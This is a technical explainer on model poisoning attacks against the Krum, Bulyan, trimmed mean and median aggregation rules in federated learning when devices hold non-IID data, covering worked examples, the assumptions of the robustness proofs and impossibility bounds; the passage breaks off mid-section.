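# Local model poisoning attacks on Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean and median when devices hold different data

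## Federated learning, the four aggregation rules and non-IID data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Phones hold photos and typed text that would improve image and language models, but much of this data is too private or too large to copy to a data centre. Each phone therefore trains on its own data and shares only model parameters. Several hospitals could train a shared medical model in the same way without showing one another their patients' records.

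The server that coordinates training never sees the devices' data, so it cannot check whether a device honestly computed its local model, the set of parameters it sends back. An attacker who controls some of the devices can make them send any numbers at all, which is called local model poisoning. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts a device's training examples and the device then trains on them as usual. Computer scientists call a participant that may send arbitrary messages Byzantine, and they have designed several Byzantine-robust rules for combining local models. Most attacks have targeted four of them: Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean and median.

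### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, divide a round into three steps.

1. The server sends the current global model, a list of d parameters, to the devices.
2. Each device starts from the global model, trains on its own data and sends the resulting local model to the server.
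3. The server applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the m local models into a new global model.

In the simplest case the training in step 2 is a single step of stochastic gradient descent. The device draws a random batch of its examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. For device i this gives

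w_i = w − η · ∂F(w, B_i)/∂w,

where w is the global model, B_i the batch, F the loss and η the step size. Devices may also take many such steps before they report, and the server may call on only a random subset of them in each round.

A device's update is w_i − w, the difference between its local model and the global model it started from. The rules discussed here work the same way on models and updates, because adding the same vector to everything the server receives shifts the result by that vector.

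### Why averaging fails

A server that doesn't expect attacks averages the vectors that devices send. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed in a two-line proof that a single device can make this average equal any vector u. With m devices in total, the device adds up what the other m − 1 send and submits m·u minus that sum.

Suppose a model has one parameter and m = 9 devices, of which c = 3 are compromised, and the six honest devices send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean is 1.0. Even if two of the compromised devices also send 1.0, the third can drag the average of all nine to −5 by sending −53. Unequal weights do not prevent this, since the proof covers every linear combination in which each device has a non-zero weight. The server would have to give the attacking device a weight of zero, which requires already knowing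 which device it is. An attacker who cannot see the other updates cannot hit a target exactly, but can still move the average arbitrarily far.

Devices can damage plain averaging without sending extreme values. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 40 devices. On two of the devices they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8, and let the devices compute their gradients normally. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The robust rules coped well with this rather crude data poisoning, reaching 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

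### What the attacker controls and knows

In Fang and colleagues' study, the attacker controls c of the m devices, fewer than half. These may include real participants' devices that the attacker has compromised and fake devices that the attacker has enrolled. They can coordinate, and each can send the server, which is honest, any local model the attacker chooses.

These attacks are untargeted. The attacker wants the global model to make errors on inputs of every kind, so that nobody can use it. A company might want to do this to a competitor's service, for example. Targeted attacks, which make a model fail only on chosen inputs, are a separate subject. The natural measure of success is attack impact, which is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the impact on plain averaging was 11.2 points. Within a single round,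 Fang and colleagues use a finer target, directed deviation, which is how far the global model moves against the direction it would have taken without the attack.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the devices and in whether they know the server's aggregation rule. With full knowledge, the attacker sees the data and local models of every device. Fang and colleagues concede that this seldom holds in practice, since federated learning is meant to keep data apart, and they use it to estimate the worst case. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the compromised devices' data and the local models those devices would have sent if honest, and has to guess the other devices' models from these. An operator might well publish the aggregation rule to win participants' trust. If the rule stays secret, the attacker crafts models against an assumed rule and hopes they work against the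 real one.

Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean must all be given an upper limit on c, the number of compromised devices. Fang and colleagues also assume that the server knows c, which favours the defence because a real operator would have to guess it.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Replacing the average with the one model that lies closest to all the others fails as soon as two devices collude, as Blanchard and colleagues explain. In the example above, suppose two compromised devices send 100 each and the third sends 25.75, which is the average of all nine updates, its own included. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set, so the server would choose 25.75, though no honest device sent anything above 1.2.

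Krum scores each local model by summing its squared Euclidean distances to the m − c − 2 other models closest to it. The model with the lowest score becomes the new global model, and the server discards the rest.

With m = 9 and c = 3, Krum scores each model by the sum of squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For an honest update of 1.0, these are all honest updates, at distances 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so its score is 0.06. The four nearest neighbours of the update at 25.75 are also honest, but they are so far away that its score is about 2,435. The two updates at 100 are close only to each other and score even higher. Krum returns 1.0, which has the lowest score. An honest model's neighbours can always all be honest, because Krum counts only m − c − 2 neighbours and there are m − c − 1 other honest models.

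Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum when 2c + 2 < m and the honest updates are accurate enough. The reasoning is that a crafted model can be selected only if it scores at least as well as the honest ones, so it cannot be very far from them. How far it can be depends on how far apart the honest models are.

Choosing a single model wastes the work of all the other devices, so Multi-Krum averages several good ones. In the original version, the server picks a model by Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats this on the remainder until it has q models. Blanchard and colleagues also mentioned a variant that needs less computation, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the q models with the lowest scores. The name Multi-Krum now usually refers to this variant. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines Multi-Krum this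 way and reports that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, also uses this variant. Its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* scores each model on its m − c − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the models with the lowest scores.

Krum's neighbour count varies between papers. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour than the original, and so does *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). The modified Krum and Multi-Krum in the 2022 paper tolerate any c below m/2, while the original needs c below (m − 2)/2.

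### Trimmed mean and median

Trimmed mean and median aggregate each of the d parameters separately, without using distances between whole models. Yin and colleagues analysed both for distributed training.

For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the m values it has received for a parameter, drops the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the remaining m − 2β. With m = 9 and β = 3, it averages the middle three values. Yin and colleagues write β as a fraction of the devices, but here it is a count. It must satisfy c ≤ β < m/2. If β is smaller than c, some extreme values from compromised devices can survive the trimming. If β is far above c, accuracy falls because the server discards honest values unnecessarily.

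For the median, the server takes the middle value of each parameter, or the mean of the middle two when m is even. When m is odd, this is the same as a trimmed mean that removes all but one value. The median needs no estimate of c. The result usually doesn't match any device's local model, because its parameters may come from different devices.

If β is at least c and fewer than half of the devices are compromised, both rules give a result for each parameter that lies between the lowest and highest honest values. A device that sends −53 can no longer pull the result down to −5.

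### Bulyan

Krum scores a model by its distance from others across all parameters, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose two honest models with a million parameters differ by 0.01 in each one, which puts them a Euclidean distance of 10 apart. A crafted model that matches one of them except in a single parameter, where it is off by 10, is also at distance 10 from that model. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address this weakness by combining Krum with a kind of trimming.

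In Bulyan, the server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected model from the pool each time, to choose up to m − 2c local models. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the chosen models' values and averages the values closest to it, up to m − 4c of them. With m = 100 and c = 20, Krum selects 60 models and the server averages 20 values per parameter. If a model with an extreme value for one parameter passes the first stage, the second should discard that value.

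In exchange, Bulyan tolerates far fewer compromised devices. Its guarantee requires m ≥ 4c + 3, so it doesn't cover the example of nine devices with three compromised, which would need at least fifteen devices in total.

| Rule | Result | Tolerance on paper | Largest c when m = 100 | Largest c when m = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | One device's whole local model | c < (m − 2)/2 | 48 | 3 |
| Bulyan | Mean of the values nearest the median, among models that Krum selected | c ≤ (m − 3)/4 | 24 | 1 |
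| Trimmed mean | Mean after dropping β values at each end | c ≤ β < m/2 | 49 | 4 |
| Median | Middle value of each parameter | c < m/2 | 49 | 4 |

These limits apply only to the number of compromised devices. Each proof also sets conditions on the honest devices and the loss, and a rule can return a poor model even when it is within its limit.

### Non-IID data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across devices when each device's examples resemble random draws from one common pool, and non-IID when the distribution differs from device to device. Data in federated learning are normally non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another receipts. McMahan and colleagues call non-IID data a defining characteristic of federated learning.

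Most experiments start from a public dataset and artificially create differences between the devices' data. Two common schemes use the labels to decide which examples each device gets.

In the group scheme, the experimenter splits the devices evenly into as many groups as there are classes. An example with label l goes to group l with probability p, and otherwise to one of the other groups. Fang and colleagues, who use this scheme, call p the degree of non-IID and set it to 0.5 by default. With ten classes, and with the remaining examples spread evenly over the other nine groups, p = 0.1 gives every group the same mixture, which is the IID case. At p = 0.5, half of a device's examples carry one label and each other label accounts for about 5.6%. At p = 1, each device holds examples of only one class. The IID value of p changes with the number of classes, and would be 0.125 for the study's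 eight-class dataset of tissue images.

The Dirichlet scheme gives each device its own random mixture of labels. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each device's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A concentration parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. All devices have the same mixture when α is very large, and each device ends up with one class as α approaches zero. Smaller values of α mean more uneven data, the opposite of p. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls the scheme common practice and treats α = 0.5 as severely uneven.

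Values of α are not always comparable between papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives each class the full α. With ten equally common classes, an α of 0.5 in the second convention corresponds to 5 in the first. The settings can be compared by the probability that two random examples from the same device share a label. For IID data with ten classes, this probability is 10%. For α = 0.5, it is 25% if each class gets the full α and 70% if the classes divide it. For the group scheme at p = 0.5, it is 28%, close to the milder Dirichlet setting.

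Uneven data lowers accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, across 100 devices with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy. Adding server momentum, a running accumulation of past updates, raised this to 76.9%. An attack's impact should therefore be measured against an attack-free baseline with the same aggregation rule and equally uneven data.

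Non-IID data affects the aggregation rules by increasing the honest spread, which is how much honest updates differ from one another. This spread has two parts. The first is sampling noise, σ, which arises because each device computes its gradient on a random batch, and another batch would have given a slightly different gradient. Larger batches reduce σ. The second part, ζ, comes from differences between the devices' data. No batch size removes it, because two devices with different data would compute different gradients even if each used every example it had.

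In the one-parameter example, the six honest updates used so far are close together, as they might be if the devices held similar data. Dissimilar data might produce updates that are more spread out but have the same mean and median.

| | Honest updates | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight set | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Spread set | −0.6, 0.0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

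With no attacker, a server that averaged the six updates would take the same step in both cases. But the honest values span a range of 0.4 in the tight set and 3.2 in the spread set, and the trimmed mean and median are guaranteed only to stay within that range. One honest device in the spread set sends −0.6, the opposite direction from the average. If a compromised device also sent −0.6, the server could not tell the two apart by their values, though the same update would stand out in the tight set.

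## Theory: what the robustness proofs assume about honest devices

Unlike an experiment, a proof about an aggregation rule covers every attack its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it guarantees nothing when those assumptions fail, and even when they hold, the error it permits may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The proofs for Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean and median all assume that honest updates are independent and identically distributed (IID), with the true gradient as their mean. Honest updates then cluster around that gradient, and a crafted update must stay near the cluster to have any influence. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which presents an attack on these rules, observes that all defences of the time relied on this assumption. Each proof combines a geometric argument, which limits how far the server's result can be from the honest updates,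 with a probabilistic one, which limits how far the honest updates are from the true gradient. The IID assumption is used mostly in the probabilistic argument.

### Krum's variance condition

In the analysis by Blanchard and colleagues, devices send gradients, which differ from single-step updates only by a constant factor. They call a rule Byzantine-resilient if its expected output points roughly the same way as the true gradient g and its random fluctuations are no wilder than those of honest gradients allow. Krum has this property if 2c + 2 < m and

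‖g‖ > η(m, c) · √d · σ.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient and σ is the sampling noise in one parameter, so √d · σ is the typical distance of a whole honest gradient from g. The factor η(m, c), which has nothing to do with the step size η, is

η(m, c) = √( 2 · ( m − c + [c(m − c − 2) + c²(m − c − 1)] / (m − 2c − 2) ) ).

For m = 100 and c = 20, the fraction is 33,160/58, or about 572, and η comes to 36.1. The true gradient must therefore be 36 times as long as the typical error of an honest device. σ falls only with the square root of the batch size, so a device whose error is as long as the gradient needs batches about 1,300 times larger to meet the condition.

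The proof bounds Krum's error using distances between honest gradients. Two independent draws from the same distribution have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², since each contributes dσ² of noise and their means cancel. If Krum selects an honest gradient, this limits the error directly. If it selects a crafted one, that gradient scored at least as well as every honest gradient. Krum leaves c + 1 gradients out of each honest gradient's neighbourhood, and at least one of these must be honest because only c are crafted. Any crafted neighbour is therefore closer than some honest gradient. Blanchard and colleagues can then replace every distance in an honest gradient's score with a distance between honest gradients, and then with 2dσ².

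Replacing the expected squared distance between two honest gradients with 2dσ² requires IID data. If devices i and j hold different data, their gradients have different means g_i and g_j, and the expected squared distance becomes 2dσ² + ‖g_i − g_j‖². Larger batches shrink only the sampling noise, 2dσ². The proof also assumes that every honest gradient has the same mean g, which is no longer true.

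The premise could still hold for a single round if the devices themselves were treated as a random sample, so that their gradients were draws from one wider distribution. The noise in Krum's condition would then include ζ, the part of the honest spread that comes from differences in data. With 20 of 100 devices compromised, even a device that used all its data in every step would typically need a gradient that differed from the true one by no more than 2.8% of ‖g‖. This would be hard to achieve on phones that hold different people's photos.

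The abstract of the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), lists biases in local datasets among the causes of Byzantine failure, along with software bugs and attackers. On that reading, a device with unusual data counts towards c even if it follows the protocol, and a strongly non-IID system might have hardly any honest devices.

### Krum late in training

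Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the true gradient converges to zero over a training run. They assume that the loss is smooth and, far from the origin, slopes down toward it, that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that honest gradients are unbiased with bounded moments. They also assume that the variance condition holds everywhere with some margin.

Near a minimum, ‖g‖ goes to zero, so the variance condition fails there unless the noise vanishes too. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the theorem as a guarantee that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η(m, c) · √d · σ. They write that compromised devices may exploit the noise inside that region to bias the server's choice.

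Suppose the typical error √d · σ stays at 0.1 while the gradient shrinks. When ‖g‖ is 10, Krum's expected output has a component along g of at least 64% of ‖g‖. When ‖g‖ is 5, this bound falls to 28%, and below 3.6 the theorem guarantees nothing, so an attacker could wait until the gradient is that small. Krum's protection is strongest early in training, when the gradient is long and honest devices broadly agree, but the last points of accuracy are gained after that protection has lapsed.

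The theorem also permits training to end at a saddle point or a poor local minimum, since the gradient is small there too. Proofs for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, commonly have this limitation even without an attacker. It matters more with an attacker, who may be steering the model towards such a point.

### Bulyan and the √d leeway

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* starts from this weakness and argues that convergence is not enough when a model has many parameters. Honest gradients differ by roughly σ in each of the d parameters, so the Euclidean distance between them is of order √d · σ, and an attacker can craft a gradient that puts all of that distance into one parameter. In the earlier example with a million parameters, this allowed an error a thousand times the ordinary difference of 0.01, and with 100 million parameters it would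 allow one ten thousand times that difference. Krum's guarantee does not exclude such an error because it concerns only the length and direction of the whole vector.

A counting argument shows that Bulyan's second stage removes this leeway. With m = 100 and c = 20, at least 40 of the 60 gradients that Krum selects are honest. If one of the 20 values that the server averages for a parameter is crafted, at most 19 are honest, so at least 21 honest values are left out, and none of them is closer to the median than the crafted value. The median lies within the range of the honest values because most of the selected values are honest. A crafted value can therefore be included in the average only if it is about as close to the middle as honest values are.

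The paper proves that the remaining error in one parameter is at most of the order of the whole gradient's spread divided by √d. In Krum's notation this is σ, the ordinary noise of one parameter. In the million-parameter example, the possible error falls from 10 to about 0.01.

This proof also assumes that the honest values for a parameter are drawn from one distribution. If they are not, the counting argument still works, but the honest values may be far apart, which would weaken the guarantee of being "about as close as honest values are". Bulyan also needs Krum's variance condition, because its convergence proof relies on Krum's. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition for Bulyan with the same constant, so the factor at m = 100 and c = 20 is again 36.1.

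Bulyan limits the error in each parameter but not the number of parameters with errors, so the total Euclidean distance can be as large as before. Bulyan trims little when an attacker changes every parameter slightly.

### Trimmed mean and median

Yin and colleagues ask a more statistical question, namely how close the final model comes to the best possible parameters when each device has a fixed set of n examples. They assume that all n · m examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss is smooth and, for their main results, that the average loss over this distribution is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. After enough rounds, the remaining distance from the best parameters is of order

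- β/(m√n) + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean, which is of order c/(m√n) + 1/√(nm) if β equals c or a fixed multiple of it;
- c/(m√n) + 1/√(nm) + 1/n for the median.

The trimmed mean needs sub-exponential (thin-tailed) gradients, whereas the median needs only bounded variance and skewness. In both error bounds, the term c/(m√n) is the error due to the attack. With c = 20 of m = 100 devices compromised and n = 600 examples on each, it is 0.0082, against 0.0041 for the ordinary statistical error 1/√(nm). If the share of compromised devices stays the same, the attack term shrinks with more data per device but not with more devices.

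The median shows why n appears there. Suppose 20 of 100 devices send huge values for one parameter. The median then falls between the 50th and 51st lowest of the 80 honest values, which for a bell-shaped distribution is about 0.32 standard deviations above the honest mean. Under the IID premise, every honest device averages n draws from the same distribution, so the standard deviation across devices equals the standard deviation of a single example divided by √n. If a single example has a standard deviation of 1 and n = 600, the attacker moves the median by about 0.013.

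If differences in data add a standard deviation of 0.5 between devices, the same attack moves the median by about 0.16, twelve times as far as in the IID case. With 100 times as much data on each device, the shift would fall to 0.0013 in the IID case but stay at 0.16 in the non-IID case. The guarantee that more data makes the attack harmless therefore depends on the IID assumption.

In the proof for the trimmed mean, one can see exactly where the premise enters. Let t be the distance of the honest mean from the true value, and s the distance of the farthest honest device from it. Then the trimmed mean is off by at most

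(m · t + 3β · s) / (m − 2β).

This inequality holds for any honest values. Yin and colleagues assume independent draws only later, to show that t and s are small when n is large. In the nine-device example, with a true value of 1.0 and β = 3, t is zero. The value of s is 0.2 for the tight set of honest updates and 1.6 for the spread set, so the permitted error rises from 0.6 to 4.8.

### Order-optimal rates and usable models

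Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve an error below order c/(m√n) + 1/√(nm), even when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The trimmed mean matches this rate, and the median does so when n is at least comparable to m. Yin and colleagues therefore call both order-optimal, which could suggest that an attacker has little left to gain.

The term describes only how the error changes with c, m and n, so it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In this notation, 1/√n and 100/√n are the same rate, as Fang and colleagues point out. The theorems hold for every attack, including theirs, which increase the error by a factor that the notation leaves out.

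That factor can be very large. Yin and colleagues also give an explicit bound on the trimmed mean's gradient error, and it is proportional to d. Let v be the noise scale of one parameter for a single example. With m = 100, β = 20, n = 600 and a million parameters, the bound is about 470,000v, even with generous values for the remaining constants. A server that discarded 99 devices and computed the gradient from one example on the remaining honest device would typically be off by at most 1,000v, well within the bound. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on d may not be the best possible.

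The median's theorem has a further condition. For m = 100 and c = 20, d times a logarithm must be below 7.2. With 600 examples per device, the logarithm alone is about 11 (again with generous constants), so the theorem does not cover even a model with one parameter. Covering a model with a million parameters would require well over 100 million honest devices.

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a rule may still work well where they are not met. In Yin and colleagues' own MNIST experiment, the median kept accuracy at 87.2% even though the experiment is also far outside the condition: the left-hand side should be below 0.5 and is about 48. But an operator with 100 devices and a neural network cannot use the theorems to predict accuracy under attack.

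For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Yin and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient is small in at least one round, which does not imply good accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, conclude from their attacks that convergence guarantees are not enough to make federated learning robust. They propose a rule guaranteed to remove malicious updates, but the guarantee also assumes that honest updates are IID.

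### Bounds that hold for any honest updates

Later work has separated the geometry from the IID premise. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly modified Krum, which counts more neighbours, and proves a bound for arbitrary vectors. The squared distance between Krum's output and the average of the honest vectors is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from that average, with

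κ = 6 · (1 + c/(m − 2c)).

For m = 100 and c = 20, κ is 8, so the output is within √8 ≈ 2.8 times the honest spread. If the data are IID, √κ can replace η(m, c) in the variance condition for the direction of the expected output.

| Compromised devices (m = 100) | η(m, c), original Krum | √κ, modified Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 36.1 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 59.3 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 104 | 4.2 |
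| 48 | 346 | 8.8 |

Much of the factor of 36 thus seems to come from the original proof technique. With 1,000 devices, 200 of them compromised, η would rise to 330, while √κ would still be 2.8. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their factor could be smaller and whether the now usual variant of Multi-Krum is resilient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* answers the second question for a modified version, again with a bound on the distance from the honest average.

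The better constants delay the point in training at which the guarantee lapses but don't remove it. When the global model minimizes the devices' average loss, their gradients average to zero but still differ because the devices hold different data. The permitted error is then a multiple of that difference, however large the batches are.

In the nine-device example, κ is 12 and the honest mean is 1.0. For the tight set, the modified Krum must return a value within 0.45 of the mean, so the global model moves in the right direction whatever the attacker does. For the spread set, the limit is 3.8, which allows a large step in the wrong direction. Impossibility results show that no rule can entirely remove this dependence on the spread among honest devices.

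## Theory: what no rule can guarantee when honest data differ

An operator can reduce only one part of the honest spread, the sampling noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, limit each part separately. Let g_i be the gradient device i would compute from all its data, ĝ_i the gradient it computes on a random batch, and g the average of g_i over the honest devices. They assume that

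- the expected value of ‖ĝ_i − g_i‖² is at most σ²;
- the average of ‖g_i − g‖² over the honest devices is at most ζ².

Here σ² covers all d parameters together, so it corresponds to dσ² in the analysis of Krum.

Momentum reduces σ without larger batches. Each device keeps a running average v_i of its own gradients and sends that to the server, updating it in every round by

v_i ← λ · v_i + (1 − λ) · ĝ_i.

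Momentum averages over about 1/(1 − λ) recent gradients, or ten if λ is 0.9. The sampling noise in those gradients is independent, so it partly cancels. The gap between g_i and g doesn't cancel, because it is much the same in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proved that momentum lets robust rules converge when data are IID, and that without momentum many rules can fail on IID data even when there is no attacker.

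Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separated the effect of small batches from that of uneven data by training a small neural network on MNIST with 17 honest devices and no attacker. They tested Krum-type rules, the trimmed mean and the median. When the devices held similar data (Dirichlet α = 10) but used batches of a single image, these rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed the gap. With very uneven data (α = 0.1) and batches of 64, the rules also did worse than plain averaging, but momentum made almost no difference.

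### No single device represents the whole

Karimireddy and colleagues give a minimal example of how differences in data make a rule inaccurate. An odd number of devices each hold one number, alternately −1 and +1, and the server needs to estimate the mean, which is close to 0. Krum and the median return −1 or +1, whichever is more common.

If five of nine devices hold −1 and four hold +1, the mean is −0.11 and the median is −1. With c set to 0, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. A device at −1 has four neighbours at distance 0 and three at distance 2, for a score of 12, while a device at +1 scores 16, so Krum returns −1. The trimmed mean with β = 3 averages −1, −1 and +1 and returns −0.33. Adding more devices while keeping one more at −1 than at +1 moves the mean closer to 0 but leaves Krum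 and the median at −1.

Both rules have returned an honest value. That would normally be enough, but no device holds a value near the mean. For its choices to average out to the mean over a whole training run, Krum would have to choose each honest device about equally often, and here it never chooses one from the minority.

In this example, an attacker may need only one device to change the result. If one of the five devices at −1 is compromised and sends +1, the outputs of Krum and the median both change from −1 to +1. The server cannot filter out the crafted value because four honest devices sent the same one. Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, in which compromised devices copy an honest one, exploits this weakness.

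Bareilles and colleagues used inputs in two clusters of this kind to find out how good Krum can be. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient, the smallest κ for which the distance bound from *Fixing by Mixing* holds for any vectors the server receives. The table gives their limits for the version of Krum that counts one more neighbour. The values for the median and trimmed mean follow from formulas listed in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

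| Compromised devices (m = 100) | Krum, at least | Krum, at most | Median, at most | Trimmed mean, at most | Floor for any rule, c/(m − 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 17 | 36 | 36 | 2.0 |

The trimmed mean's guarantee improves steadily as the number of compromised devices falls. Krum's guarantee cannot, because even with one compromised device in a hundred, its output can be about as far from the honest average as a typical honest device is. The same is true of the median, which, like Krum, returns the majority value in the two-cluster example.

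Karimireddy and colleagues also point out an error in the original proof for Krum. The proof bounds the expected distance between two honest gradients. This bound is valid for devices fixed in advance, but Krum picks its device after seeing the gradients, so the choice depends on their noise. The limits in the table don't have this problem because they hold for any set of vectors.

### Two worlds the server cannot tell apart

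An unusual update may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from an honest device with unusual data, in which case it may be especially valuable. Karimireddy and colleagues derived a lower bound from this dilemma. For any training algorithm, there is a problem on which the squared gradient of the honest devices' average loss, at the model the algorithm returns, is at least of order δζ², where δ = c/m is the compromised share.

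A model with one parameter, w, is enough for the proof. Suppose each device has the loss ½(w − t)², where t is the value of w that best fits its own data. A share δ of the devices have t = a, and the rest have t = 0. The messages these devices send could come from either of two scenarios.

- In world A, every device is honest. The average loss is lowest at w = δa.
- In world B, the devices with t = a are compromised and only pretend to have such data. The honest devices' average loss is lowest at w = 0.

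The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so it must return the same w. The two correct answers are δa apart, so any w is at least δa/2 away from one of them. With this loss, the size of the gradient equals the distance from the minimum, so the squared gradient is at least δ²a²/4 in one of the worlds.

It remains to express a in terms of the honest spread. In world B the honest devices all have the same loss, so ζ is 0. In world A, a share δ of the gradients lie (1 − δ)a from the average and the others lie δa from it, which gives

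ζ² = δ(1 − δ)²a² + (1 − δ)δ²a² = δ(1 − δ)a².

Substituting this for a², the squared gradient is at least δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), which is more than δζ²/4.

For example, with δ = 0.2 and a = 10, the correct answers are 2 and 0, and ζ is 4. A server that returns 1 is off by 1 in both worlds, and any other answer is further off in one of them.

Longer training, full batches or a cleverer aggregation rule would not help, because the same ambiguity would remain even if the server had every device's entire loss function. Information from another source would help. A clean sample of the server's own data might make it possible to determine which case holds, but Ruan and colleagues note that servers often have no such sample.

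The bound falls slowly as fewer devices are compromised. If 20% of devices are compromised, no algorithm can guarantee a gradient shorter than 0.22ζ. At 1%, the limit is still 0.05ζ, so a twentyfold cut in compromised devices reduces it by a factor of only about 4.5. But the bound is for the worst problem with a given ζ and measures gradients, so it can't be used to predict how many percentage points of accuracy a particular system would lose.

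The same two worlds show that robustness can cause error even when nobody attacks. In world B, at w = 0, every honest gradient is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must return zero. It must then return zero in world A too, where the true average gradient is −δa, so training stays at 0 and ignores a fifth of the honest devices. The squared error is c/(m − c) times ζ². For 100 honest devices, that is 25% of ζ² if the rule is built to tolerate 20 compromised devices and 67% if it is built to tolerate 40. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that this worst-case error grows with the number of compromised devices a rule can tolerate. An operator who sets c high as a precaution may therefore get a less accurate model whenever there is no attack.

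### When one model suits every honest device

The lower bound depends on honest devices wanting different models. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach an optimum if the differences between honest gradients shrink along with the average gradient:

average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ B² · ‖g‖², for some constant B.

Every g_i must then be zero wherever g is zero, so a model that is optimal on average is optimal for each honest device. World A violates this condition because, at its optimum w = δa, the honest gradients average to zero but are −(1 − δ)a for some devices and δa for the others.

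Under this condition, and ignoring sampling noise, a rule with coefficient κ returns a vector within √κ · B · ‖g‖ of g. If κB² is below 1, that error is shorter than g itself, so the server always steps partly in the right direction. Near the optimum, the honest gradients become almost identical, and a crafted gradient must be almost identical to them to have any influence. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with momentum also converges when gradients are noisy, as long as B² is below a limit proportional to 1/δ.

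This exception is narrow for the standard rules. With 20 of 100 devices compromised, the upper limits in the table guarantee κB² < 1 for Krum only if B is below 0.36, and for the trimmed mean only if B is below 0.61. Throughout training, the distance between an honest gradient and the average gradient would typically have to be less than 36% of the average gradient's length for Krum, or 61% for the trimmed mean.

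Karimireddy and colleagues consider the condition typical of realistic deep learning because modern networks are often overparameterised, with enough parameters to fit all the training data. The condition is plausible for a large image classifier when the devices label their pictures consistently and training continues until the loss is close to zero, but much less plausible for a small model on a phone. It also fails when honest data conflict. If two people start a message with the same words and continue it differently, no model can predict both continuations with certainty unless the input reveals who is typing.

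Even where the condition holds, the theorem concerns only the training loss. An overparameterised network can usually fit its training data in many ways, some of which work better than others on new data, and the theorem does not rule out an attacker influencing which one the server reaches.

Older work on distributed optimization uses a similar idea, called redundancy. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), an algorithm can find the honest devices' exact optimum if and only if that optimum stays the same when any c of the honest devices are left out. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) cites the view that this redundancy arises naturally in distributed sensing and learning, but according to the first paper, noise makes it hard to achieve in practice.

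### The breakdown point

With c < m/2, honest devices always outnumber compromised ones, and rules such as the median tolerate any such c on paper. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the true limit is lower when data differ. They combine the two assumptions above into one:

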